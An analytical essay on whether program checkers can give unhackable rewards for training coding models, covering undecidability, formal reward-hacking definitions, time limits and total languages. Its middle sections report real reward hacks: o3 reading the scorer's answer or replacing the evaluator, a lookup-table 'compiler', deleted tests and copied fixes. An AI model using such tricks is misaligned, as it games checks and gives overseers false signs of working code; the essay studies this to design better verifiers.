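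For the halting problem, a length of about L bits is also enough. The full table for programs of up to L bits has 2^(L+1) − 1 entries, but Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, explains how a single number, the count of those programs that halt, can replace it. Given this count, one runs all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and the others will never stop. *From Philosophy to Program Size* states that the answers for N programs contain only log₂ N bits of information.

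The same method works for squaring if every submitted program is known to halt on every input. It then requires knowing how many of the programs return a wrong answer on some input. The method searches all the programs for errors in parallel until that many have failed, and the remaining programs are correct.

An exact checker must be far larger if submitted programs may run forever. This follows from the properties of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program halts if coin tosses determine its bits. The first N binary digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to N bits halt, and no program much shorter than N bits can compute those digits. Running more and more programs for longer and longer gives rising estimates of Ω, and each digit eventually settles at its true value.

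For any position i, we can write a program that, on input n, waits until an estimate after the n-th has 1 as its i-th digit, and then returns n × n. If the i-th digit of Ω is 1, this program squares every number. If the digit is 0, the program runs forever on all large inputs. A checker that judged the program correctly would therefore reveal the digit. Stating i takes only about log₂ i bits, so programs of up to L bits can cover 2^L/c digits, for some constant c. A checker that judges all of these programs correctly must be about that many bits long, comparable in size to the full table.

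For programs that always halt, the obstacle is finding the right checker, not its size. If the longest permitted answer had 100,000 characters, a checker of the same length would be unremarkable. But no algorithm can take L and produce the count of programs that halt, because that would solve the halting problem. Even someone who was told the count could not use it in practice, because they would have to wait for the last halting program to finish. Chaitin notes that the time needed for the first N digits of Ω to settle grows faster than any computable function of N, and the wait for the last halting program grows just as fast in terms of L.

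Mathematicians have solved the halting problem for some very short programs. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* settles it for all programs of up to 84 bits, or twelve 7-bit characters, on one simple machine. The paper runs each program for up to 100 instructions, then proves that those still running would never halt. Longer programs need new proofs, and no general method can supply them all.

So the finite-length objection is right that an exact checker exists for everything a model can write, but it doesn't give a trainer a way to obtain it.

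### Self-reference and observed reward hacking

Moser and colleagues call their failing program "the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking". Some recorded hacks depend on the judge in a similar way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one test, o3 wrote a program that searched the running scoring software for the correct answer and returned it. In another, its program replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success.

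METR found that o3 hacked 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks and did so more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. This access to the judge may have made hacking easier, but METR notes that the second set was also harder and used different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access.

A patch from Rajan's audit is perhaps closer to *Flip*, because it checks which function called it and behaves differently inside two particular test functions. But it only detects that a test is running. None of these hacks works out the verdict and then acts against it, as *Flip* does.

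Most reported hacks are simpler. In early runs for *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks, models copied fixes from a project's version history or from spare copies of its code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists other known methods, including deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a signal that means success.

Many wrong programs pass without being deliberate hacks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a data format parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Deliberate exploits were rare, and more often the features worked separately but not together.

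The most extreme exploit that Zhao and colleagues describe is the same hack as *Table*. The agent's supposed C compiler consisted of a 2,900-line table of outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the table because its visible score was higher.

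Rajan found a similar pattern in runs that had already earned a reward. Language models reviewed 384 of these runs, from a training set released by NVIDIA, and judged nine of the fixes to be wrong. Seven were incomplete or broke something else. The other two passed because the tests covered only unrelated changes.

Reward gives a policy little incentive to write *Flip*, even if it can. A sound checker rejects *Flip* and gives it no reward. A test suite with a three-second limit also rejects it, because *Flip* must run the suite on itself before answering. The suite waits up to three seconds for *Flip*, so *Flip* always runs out of time. If a checker accepts wrong programs, a program like *Table* usually gets the same reward and is easier to write. *Flip* may also be too long to submit because it contains the whole checker, unless submitted programs can call an installed copy.

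The hacks that do occur can often be blocked one at a time. *Maco-RL* removed the version history and spare copies, and protected the test files from changes. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in another training set, Rajan's software produced a new test that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails. Such changes to a checker can never make it exact for arbitrary programs, but a policy may not be able to exploit the errors that remain.

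## What a checker's errors do to a reward

Whether a policy can exploit the errors that remain depends on what counts as exploiting them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions: the true one, which measures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the training uses. Under each function a policy has a value, which is the average reward it earns. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

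J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ is the value under the proxy and J₂ the value under the true reward. Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true value. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares equally about all three. If only the attic earns reward, the robot earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have those two rooms clean. If the attic and the bedroom both earn reward, no choice of rooms earns more than another while leaving fewer rooms clean.

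That second reward becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose that each day it cleans the attic and the kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise cleans nothing. On average, it earns a reward of 0.9 and cleans 1.8 rooms a day. If it switches to cleaning only the bedroom every day, its reward rises to 1 but it cleans just one room a day.

### The theorem

A reward function is trivial if every policy has the same value under it. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A proxy is obviously unhackable if it is trivial or if it is equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

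The proof is short if a policy can pick one of two plans at random at the start and then follow it. Policies that write programs can do this, since a mixture of two distributions over programs is also a distribution over programs. Suppose two non-trivial reward functions, a proxy and the true reward, are unhackable. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Consider a mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value under each function rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum. Any policy π therefore has the same proxy value as the mixture with some λ = α, and the same true value as the mixture with some λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than π under one function and lower under the other, so the functions are hackable, which contradicts the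 assumption. Hence α and β are equal for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

The theorem still holds when we consider only policies whose proxy value is within a fixed distance of the maximum, however small that distance is. It also holds when we consider only policies that are almost deterministic.

### Sound checkers

For a given coding task, the truth is the probability that a policy writes a correct program, and the reward is the probability that it writes a program the checker accepts. Skalse and colleagues do not discuss program checkers, so the results for code below are derived from the definitions and are not their findings.

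In this example, a proof checker for squaring accepts *Multiply* but rejects *Add-up* when its hint is missing. Policy A writes *Multiply* in 20% of its attempts and *Add-up* in the other 80%. Policy B writes *Multiply* in half of its attempts and *Double* in the other half.

| | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected | Wrong and rejected | Reward | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
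| **Policy B** | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving from policy A to policy B raises the reward from 0.2 to 0.5 but halves the share of correct programs, even though no wrong program receives a reward. *Add-up* and *Double* both earn 0, so a policy loses no reward by replacing one with the other. A model that programs well but has had little training on a proof language might start out much like policy A.

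Soundness still gives a trainer a guarantee. Every accepted program is correct, so

truth = reward + probability of a correct program that the checker rejects.

The fraction of a policy's programs that are correct is therefore at least as high as its average reward. If the reward is 0.95, at least 95% of the programs are correct, however the policy learned to write them, and if the reward is 1, all of them are correct.

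The same equation limits how far the share of correct programs can fall as the reward rises. That share falls only if the share of wrongly rejected programs shrinks by more than the reward grows, so it cannot fall if the policy starts with no wrongly rejected programs. The possible loss is also small when the reward is near its maximum. For example, a policy with a reward of 0.9 whose programs are all correct can move to a reward of 0.95 with 95% of its programs correct, but for any policy with a reward above 0.9, at least 90% of programs are correct.

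Some experimental evidence also favours checkers that err by rejecting. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports experiments in which small language models explained why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. The researchers could compute exactly which facts had determined each decision. One flawed reward gave credit for citing enough facts but did not penalise irrelevant ones. Models trained on it padded their explanations, and their score under that reward reached 0.940 while their true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Across four flawed rewards, those that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage, for a given rate of ranking errors, as those that scored too low. The difference was in the same direction in repeat runs, but they could not establish its size. Explaining a decision is also a different task from writing a program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi,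 2026), a review of 58 studies, found that wrong acceptances can stall or wreck training if the policy learns to trigger them, whereas random errors mostly slow learning and wrong rejections remove some of the signal.

### Complete checkers

A complete checker accepts every correct program, so the inequality reverses:

truth = reward − probability of a wrong program that the checker accepts.

With a complete checker, the reward is only an upper limit on the fraction of programs that are correct. A reward of 0.1 proves that at most 10% are correct, but a reward of 1 proves nothing, since a policy that always writes *Table* can earn it on a suite of ten tests. The danger also comes late in training, not early. A policy with a low reward writes few correct programs to begin with, but one with a reward near 1 may stop writing them almost entirely without any drop in reward.

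Moya and colleagues study this case, assuming that the checker accepts every correct answer. If p is the probability that the checker accepts an answer and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then the probability that an answer is correct is p(1 − q). Training raises the reward but produces fewer correct answers when p rises and q rises enough to lower p(1 − q). For example, if p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the probability of a correct answer falls from 45% to 42%.

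They also prove that a monitor cannot detect such a fall if its only information about correctness is the checker's verdicts. The training record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. A sound checker's errors are hidden in a similar way, because its verdicts don't show which rejected programs were correct. In the move from A to B, the trainer sees only the reward rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers by other means and using the results to correct the training.

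If a checker rejects some correct programs and accepts some incorrect ones, a policy's reward gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often its programs are correct. A policy that always writes a correct program the checker rejects gets a reward of 0, and one that always writes an incorrect program the checker accepts gets a reward of 1.

### When an inexact checker is unhackable

These cases cover every inexact checker that accepts some programs and rejects others, on any task that some programs solve and others don't. Each such checker gives a reward that is hackable over the set of all policies. A checker for arbitrary programs must make infinitely many errors, so its reward is hackable unless the checker accepts all programs or rejects all of them.

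Partial credit does not make a computable reward unhackable. Suppose the reward is a computable score that varies between programs, such as the share of tests passed. If it were unhackable, it would have to rank policies exactly as actual correctness does, so all correct programs would share one score and all incorrect programs would share a lower one. A checker that accepted only the programs with the higher score would then be exact, which Rice's theorem rules out.

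The theorem has an exception for finite sets of policies. For these, Skalse and colleagues proved that any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement, because such a proxy may not exist if the policies all lie on one line. For example, three policies might write *Multiply* in 20%, 50% and 80% of attempts and *Double* otherwise. Any reward that distinguishes all three ranks them by their share of *Multiply*, either upwards or downwards, so it is either equivalent to the true reward or ranks them in the opposite order.

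Policies that always write the same program show how the exception can work for code. Such a policy can gain reward only by switching from a program the checker rejects to one it accepts. If the checker is sound, the new program is correct, and if it is complete, the old program was wrong, so in either case the true reward cannot fall. On a single task, then, a checker that makes only one kind of error is unhackable for these policies.

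This protection disappears when the reward is an average over several tasks. Suppose one policy solves all ten tasks in a set but writes only two of the programs in a form the checker accepts, while another solves five in an accepted form and fails the rest. Neither policy chooses at random, yet they have the same average rewards and true success rates as policies A and B, respectively. Language models usually do choose at random, which also removes the protection.

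Skalse and colleagues call their definition of unhackability "arguably too strict". A single pair of policies is enough to make two reward functions hackable, even if no training run would ever move from one policy to the other. So although unhackability guarantees that hacking will not happen, two hackable functions may never lead to it.

### Three meanings of "unhackable"

People who call a reward unhackable may mean any of three things:

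- The reward never pays for wrong code.
- Any policy with the highest possible reward writes only correct programs.
- The reward and the truth never move in opposite directions.

Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that says automatic checks effectively eliminate reward hacking, because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That argument is about never rewarding wrong code. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2018 result that, for any desired behaviour, some reward function makes it optimal. They point out that this result concerns only the best policy, while their own definition of hackability covers the ranking of all policies. In the example of policies A and B, the checker never rewards wrong code and its highest reward requires perfect code, yet its reward is still hackable.

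Even though program correctness is undecidable, a sound checker is enough to ensure that wrong code is never rewarded. For squaring, a checker that accepts only the exact text of *Multiply* is sound.

The same checker ensures that the best policy for squaring is correct, because only a policy that always writes *Multiply* earns a reward of 1. Every other solvable task also has such a checker, but no single checker works for all of them. Suppose a sound checker read a specification and a program, and accepted at least one program for every specification that some program meets. Give it the specification "return 1 if M halts on w, and 0 if it doesn't". One of two one-line programs meets this, though we may not know which. We could submit every possible program in turn until the checker accepted one, then run that program to learn whether M halts on w. No algorithm can do this for every M and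 w. Every sound checker for a language that can express these specifications therefore leaves some solvable tasks on which no program earns a reward. On those tasks, even a policy that writes only wrong programs gets the highest possible reward, which is 0.

For arbitrary programs, undecidability rules out any non-trivial reward that never moves in the opposite direction from true correctness, because such a reward would need an exact checker. If programs have a maximum length, an exact checker exists, but no general method can find it.

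### Can a fixed reward stay effective?

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) makes the broader claim that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", so developers must keep rebuilding the verifier as the model improves. It argues that people cannot state everything they want, and often notice an omission only when a program exposes it. Any verifier therefore only approximates their intent, and training pushes the model toward programs that pass the verifier but don't do what people intended. A footnote adds that Rice's theorem independently supports the claim.

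The paper's main evidence comes from training a Qwen model to fix bugs, with and without a monitor that reads the full record of the agent's commands and web requests. The monitor looks for shortcuts such as opening the original fix on GitHub, and the training software penalises runs that use them. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

| Share of runs | Without monitor | With monitor |
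|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

In the training run without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts. Late in training, the share of attempts that passed without a shortcut fell sharply.

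This is good evidence that a test-based reward can teach a model to look up answers, but weaker evidence about wrong programs. An agent that copies the official fix will usually have submitted a correct program, which the tests are right to accept. The agent broke an unstated rule about how to find the fix. The monitor also determines which passes count as clean, so a shortcut missing from its list would raise the clean score. The Qwen Team updated that list during training but compared the results only with training without a monitor, so a list fixed at the start might have done as well.

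A second experiment trained models to write web pages. When the judge was a model that looked at screenshots, with or without the source code, the trained models wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. A judge that operated the pages in a browser led to higher test scores without the growth in length. Nobody had a complete specification of a good web page, so this gap also comes from unclear intent. The improvement came from using a better judge, not from updating a judge as the model grew stronger. In a third experiment, the Qwen Team removed bug-fixing tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. This fixed problems in the specifications without changing the method of checking, and results improved on two of three benchmarks.

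The claim therefore depends on intent being unclear, and Rice's theorem supports much less of it than the footnote suggests. If the specification is complete and the checker is sound, even a more capable policy cannot earn a reward with a wrong program. Even if the proof checker for squaring never changed, a reward of 1 would still mean the code is correct. The paper also cites Skalse and colleagues for the claim that reward hacking is an inevitable result of sustained optimisation, but they do not claim this.

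Computability does support one part of the argument. *The Verification Horizon* notes that a reward can fail by being hacked or by no longer providing a useful signal. A fixed sound checker for a rich specification language must eventually fail in the second way, because some solvable tasks have no program that it accepts. A policy that already earns every available reward learns nothing more from that checker, even if it could still learn to solve those tasks. Developers can always extend the checker, but some solvable tasks will remain uncovered.

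## Time limits: judging only what happens within T steps

*Wait* and *Lapse* defeat a checker because nobody can say in advance how long M will run. A time limit removes this difficulty because the checker then has to decide only whether a program returns the right answer within T steps, not whether it ever does.

Nearly every code grader has such a limit, like the three seconds in the textbook example. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) proposed a related requirement for AI systems, that they always halt. They call a system aligned if all its outputs pass a given test. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary systems, but they argue that the halting requirement makes it decidable. They published a fuller version in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

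### Running programs with a step counter

An algorithm can check whether a program halts on a given input within T steps with the right output by running it for at most T steps and looking at the result. This always finishes, so the question is decidable. Cousot and colleagues note that halting within a stated number of steps remains decidable for any finite set of inputs.

Moser and colleagues apply the same idea to the searcher, the algorithm that looks for an improvement in a list of proposals. No searcher can be reliable for their original, true score, so they replace it with a timed score, which is 1 if the program outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps and 0 otherwise. They state in Theorem 3 that a searcher with three limits always halts and is sound and weakly complete for the timed score. The limits are T steps for running a program, B proposals, and T_E steps for generating each proposal.

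The searcher first runs the current program for up to T steps and records its timed score. For each of the first B proposals, it then runs the generating code for up to T_E steps. If a proposal appears in that time, the searcher runs it for up to T steps; otherwise it moves on to the next. It returns the first proposal with a higher timed score than the current program, or "none" if it finds none. If T and T_E are a million steps and B is 100, the search simulates at most 201 million steps.

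The searcher is weakly complete only when all B proposals appear in time. The caps don't have to be constants, since the proof works for any numbers the searcher can compute from the current program and the generating code.

The method also extends to agents that interact with an environment, under stricter conditions. Moser and colleagues require a fixed number of rounds, finitely many actions and observations, a cap on computation in each round, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. An agent that receives one of four observations in each of ten rounds has at most 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so an algorithm can go through them all and compute the expected reward exactly. If rewards can be any computable real numbers, deciding which of two agents scores higher can be undecidable again, because no algorithm can always tell whether two such numbers are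 equal.

### Why the self-referential program runs out of time

The program that defeated the untimed searcher runs the searcher on a list that includes the program itself, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks the program and 1 otherwise. The timed searcher judges this program by simulating it. If the program finished in t steps, with t no greater than T, its run would include a simulation of all t steps plus some other work, so it would take more than t steps, a contradiction. The program therefore doesn't finish within T steps, and its timed score is 0. The searcher correctly returns "none", because every other entry on the list is the current program, which also scores 0.

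If the program runs without a limit, however, it eventually receives the answer "none" and outputs 1. Its true score is 1, so the searcher has missed a real improvement. The answer "none" is correct only for the time-limited score, which has replaced the true score.

### Fixed limits, growing limits and chosen inputs

What a time limit achieves depends on which inputs it covers and whether it grows with them.

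When the same limit of T steps applies to every input, a program can read at most T symbols before time runs out, because reading each symbol takes at least one step. It therefore cannot distinguish two inputs that begin with the same T symbols. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses this fact to decide whether two programs agree within T steps, meaning that on every input they either both halt in time with the same output or both fail to halt in time. The algorithm runs both programs for T steps on every input of at most T symbols. The infinitely many longer inputs cannot reveal a new difference.

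This kind of agreement is far from equivalence. No program can square every number within T steps, because the answers get too long to write down in that time. If the reference is *Multiply*, the algorithm compares programs only on the numbers that *Multiply* can square within T steps. A program agrees with *Multiply* if it quickly looks up those squares in a table, even if it loops forever on all other inputs. But a copy of *Multiply* that first wastes T steps does not agree with it, even though it computes the same function.

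Franco and Gershenson use such slow copies to show that agreement within T steps is not a semantic property, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. If the reference doesn't finish within T steps on any input, it agrees with every other program that also doesn't, whatever those programs would eventually compute.

A time limit that grows with the input allows programs to do more. Suppose a program may take somewhat longer on each number than *Multiply* does. A grader can enforce this by stopping any program that exceeds its limit, so every run ends. Correctness on all inputs is still undecidable, as a small change to *Lapse* shows. *Lapse* runs M for n steps, and the new version runs it for only as many steps as n has digits. The new version takes little longer than *Multiply*, so it stays within a suitable limit. Like *Lapse*, it is correct on every input exactly when M never halts. Franco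 and Gershenson give a similar construction for any reference program that always halts.

A checker often cannot decide whether a program would always finish on its own within a time limit that grows with the input. In *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Gajser (2013) studied this question for Turing machines, the simple model computers of computability theory. He proved that for machines with several tapes, the question is undecidable exactly when the limit allows at least n + 1 steps on inputs of n symbols, for every n. A machine needs n + 1 steps to read the whole input and detect its end.

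The proof uses a program that, on an input of n symbols, simulates M for n + 1 steps and loops forever if M halts within them. This program stays within the time limit exactly when M never halts. But a limit of five steps for all inputs is easy to verify. A program can read at most five symbols in five steps, so running it for five steps on each of the finitely many inputs of up to five symbols shows whether it meets the limit on all inputs.

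One-tape machines are slower, and Gajser showed that an algorithm can verify any reasonable limit on their running time that grows more slowly than n log n. But this is possible only because such limits rule out most useful programs. One-tape machines that fast can answer only those yes-or-no questions that a device with a fixed amount of memory could also answer.

Most code graders run a program on a few chosen inputs with a time limit. This is ordinary testing, and *Table* passes as easily as it would without the limit.

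### What a halting requirement delivers

Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and so always halts. If every input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and an algorithm can run the network on each one and test the output. An agent that calls the network repeatedly may never stop, so they propose a global counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. They conclude that when halting is decidable, alignment and other non-trivial properties become decidable too, "although not necessarily tractable".

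The argument works because Melo and colleagues fix the length of the input as well as requiring the program to halt. Halting alone isn't enough, since *Lapse* always halts, yet no algorithm can decide for every M whether it is correct. If an agent's counter restarts with each new message, or its allowance grows with the length of a conversation, every run may end while the agent's behaviour over all possible conversations remains undecidable.

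Even where the conclusion holds, the check is rarely practical. A 50-character prompt, at eight bits per character, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values. Melo and colleagues suggest that a bound of about 2⁸⁰ is tractable, unlike the 2^1,000,000 states of a one-megabit memory. But checking 2⁸⁰ cases at a billion per second would take 38 million years.

They also describe a method that takes less computation because it tests each output only once, when the system produces it. If an output fails, a filter replaces it with a default output that passes. This works for any system that halts and so gives the filter an output to test. A chatbot's default could be a refusal. The method is much less useful for correctness, where the default has to be a right answer. For squaring, the default on input n would have to be n², so anyone who could supply it would already have solved the task.

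Another of their proposals is to write the halting requirement into the reward:

U = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t. After some time, the cost must exceed every possible reward. Melo and colleagues say that this guarantees halting. It does make stopping the best choice, but a trained policy may not have learned to make the best choice. A counter that cuts off the run works whatever the policy has learned.

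Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting machines to finite, halting ones makes the problem decidable only for one fixed configuration at a time. He argues that a system that can modify itself needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might become. No algorithm can provide this in general, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure.

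The objection succeeds if later versions of the system can grow without limit. But if the same caps on memory and running time apply to every later version, there are finitely many configurations, so exhaustive checking is again possible in principle. Gumbau Mezquita adds that even one fixed configuration can be intractable to check, and Melo and colleagues accept this. They also acknowledge that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned.

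### Rising timed scores and falling true scores

An update that raises the timed score cannot lower the true score when there is only one task, but it can when there are several. Moser and colleagues' Proposition 2 describes a series of updates that each raise the timed score and lower the true one.

Suppose there are six tasks, and a program solves a task if it outputs 1. The original program solves all six, but it idles past the time limit before each answer. The first update makes it answer one task immediately and another incorrectly. The second and third updates each do the same to two more tasks.

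| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that measures the timed score without error accepts all three updates. None of the programs inspects the gate or exploits a bug in the tests. The gate cannot detect that the updates break slow solutions, because it had already counted those solutions as failures.

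Like the reward from a sound checker, the timed score is a lower bound on the true score. In the example, the two scores meet at 3, so the timed score can rise further only if the true score rises too.

Whether the updates do any harm depends on the specification. If users need an answer within the limit, a late answer is useless to them and the last program is the best of the four. But if the trainer chose a three-second limit only to keep training fast, and would accept a correct program that takes ten seconds, the updates have halved the number of tasks that the program solves.

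Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the usual limit for each round but occasionally re-evaluating with a larger one. With a limit three times as long, the four programs in the example would score 6, 5, 4 and 3, which reveals the decline. The trainer has to re-evaluate earlier versions too, since the last program scores 3 under either limit. No single larger limit works for every case, because the original program could idle for even longer. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of re-evaluations.

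### The cost of the check

Simulating a program for T steps takes at least about T steps, and no exact method can be much faster on every program. Suppose a checker could always decide in far fewer than T steps whether a program outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps. A program could then run this checker on itself, do the opposite of what the checker predicts, and still finish in time, so the checker would be wrong about that program. A time limit therefore avoids this contradiction only if the checker can take roughly T steps or more.

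Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the question, so it matters how T is written. In binary, a limit of a billion steps takes only 30 digits, and each extra digit doubles the largest limit that can be expressed. The work can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the question. *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (2026) defines the bounded halting problem as deciding whether a given machine halts on a given input within T steps, where T is written in binary. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it can be solved in exponential time and that every other problem solvable in exponential time can be quickly translated into it. Therefore, no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

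This result doesn't prevent ordinary testing, because the trainer chooses T and can keep it small. If a policy writes 16 programs for a question and a grader runs each on ten tests with a three-second limit, the runs take at most eight minutes, or less in parallel.

Deciding whether any input at all makes a program fail is harder. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied a question of this form for neural networks that have at most four neurons per layer and run repeatedly on their own output. They asked whether any starting point in a given region leads to a given target region within T repetitions. Without a limit on repetitions, the question is undecidable. With T written in binary, it is NEXP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can confirm in exponential time when given a suitable hint. With T written in unary,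 as a row of T marks, it is NP-complete. A suitable starting point is then easy to confirm, but no known method always finds one quickly.

Trying every input is impractical even under a short time limit. If T is 100 steps and inputs are made of 0s and 1s, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ inputs of up to 100 symbols. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 80 trillion years.

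## Languages in which every program halts, and what types can decide

A time limit cuts off a program that runs too long, but a language can instead be designed so that every program it accepts halts on every input. Such a language is called total. It excludes *Wait*, which may run M forever, but it can allow *Lapse*, which runs M for only n steps. Correctness is undecidable in any total language that can express *Lapse*, and also in some much weaker languages, including one with no loops.

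### Programs without loops

Let D be a polynomial with integer coefficients, such as x² − 61(y + 1)² − 1, and take this program, whose inputs are natural numbers:

```
Root(x, y):
    if D(x, y) = 0, return 1
    otherwise, return 0
```

*Root* does a fixed number of additions, subtractions and multiplications, then makes one comparison, so it always halts. A type checker accepts it because every value in it is a whole number. If the specification is "always return 0", *Root* is correct exactly when D has no solution in natural numbers. For the polynomial above, *Root* returns 0 for every x below 1,766,319,049, but returns 1 at that x when y = 226,153,979.

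In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a general method of deciding whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. This was the tenth problem on his list. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no such method exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every D, whether *Root* is equivalent to a program that always returns 0. (*Root* takes as many inputs as D has variables.)

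*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) uses this result to prove Rice's theorem without a self-referential program, and outlines how a polynomial can represent a computation. The variables encode a record of a run of M, and equations require each step in the record to follow from the one before. Two equations c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 0 can be merged into one, c₁² + c₂² = 0, and repeating this leaves a single polynomial that has a root exactly when M halts. *Root* takes a supposed record of a halting run as input and checks whether it is genuine, without running M. The endless search that *Wait* does in a loop becomes a search through the infinitely many inputs to *Root*.

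The undecidability depends on the comparison with zero. Beck's *Zur Entscheidbarkeit der funktionalen Äquivalenz* (1975) uses the same program with 0 and 1 swapped, and notes that equivalence is decidable for programs that only compute a polynomial, since one can compare the coefficients. Adding the comparison with zero makes equivalence undecidable even for Beck's programs, which all use the same polynomial and differ only in the number substituted for one of its variables.

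### Loop programs

Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), described a total language with five instructions: X = Y, X = X + 1, X = 0, LOOP X and END. The variables hold natural numbers of any size. LOOP X repeats the instructions before the matching END as many times as the value of X when the loop begins. Changing X inside the loop makes no difference, so every loop ends. This program squares N:

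```
F = 0
LOOP N
    LOOP N
        F = F + 1
    END
END
```

Loop programs can also compute powers, the n-th prime number and nearly every other function of ordinary arithmetic. But they cannot compute everything that an always-halting program can, and neither can any other total language whose programs an algorithm can list. An always-halting program can take a number n, run the n-th program in the list on input n, and add 1 to the result. Its output differs from that of the n-th program on input n, so no program in the list computes the same function.

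A program that is guaranteed to halt can also take impractically long to do so. With one level of loops, running time grows at most in proportion to the largest starting number. Two levels allow exponential growth, and each further level allows much faster growth. Meyer and Ritchie remarked that a program whose running time needed the seventh level "might just as well contain an infinite loop", because on any input above 2 it would outlast the galaxy.

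In *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970), Tsichritzis gave an algorithm that decides equivalence for Loop programs without nested loops, and proved that no algorithm can do so for programs with two levels of nesting. Beck then studied the effect of adding an instruction to the language without nesting, either one that subtracts 1 (leaving zero unchanged) or one that adds two variables.

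| Language | Is equivalence decidable? | Can a program square n? |
|---|---|---|
| Loops without nesting | Yes | No |
| The same, with subtraction of 1 | Yes | No |
| The same, with subtraction of 1 and addition of two variables | No | Yes |
| Two levels of nesting | No | Yes |

*Root* can be written in both undecidable languages. Two nested loops are enough to multiply, as in the squaring program, and to subtract. D can be written as p − q, where p and q have only positive coefficients, so the program can avoid negative numbers by testing whether p and q are equal. With an instruction for adding two variables, a single loop can multiply X by Y by adding X to a total Y times.

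For the first two languages, Beck translated programs into statements about natural numbers that use addition but never multiply two variables. In 1930, Mojżesz Presburger published a method for deciding whether any such statement is true. The decision can still be slow. Hunt, Constable and Sahni (1980), in *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence*, showed that equivalence for Loop programs without nesting is NP-complete.

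A trainer who accepted only Loop programs without nesting could therefore check exactly whether a program matches a reference program, which would make the reward unhackable. But the policy could not write a program that squares its input. By Meyer and Ritchie's bound, a program of k instructions without nested loops takes fewer than 2ᵏ × n steps on an input n above zero. Each step raises the largest stored number by at most 1, so computing n² from n takes at least n² − n steps, which exceeds the bound once n is large enough.

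A similar limit applies to rewards for shorter or simpler code. Meyer and Ritchie proved that no algorithm can find every possible reduction in a Loop program's instruction count or nesting depth that doesn't increase its running time.

### What type checkers decide

An ordinary type checker avoids undecidable questions by solving an easier problem. It works out the type of each expression from the types of its parts. For example, the sum of two numbers is a number. This doesn't require determining which branch will run or what value a variable will hold, so the checker can finish after reading the text. Whether a program passes is a property of its text rather than its behavior, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

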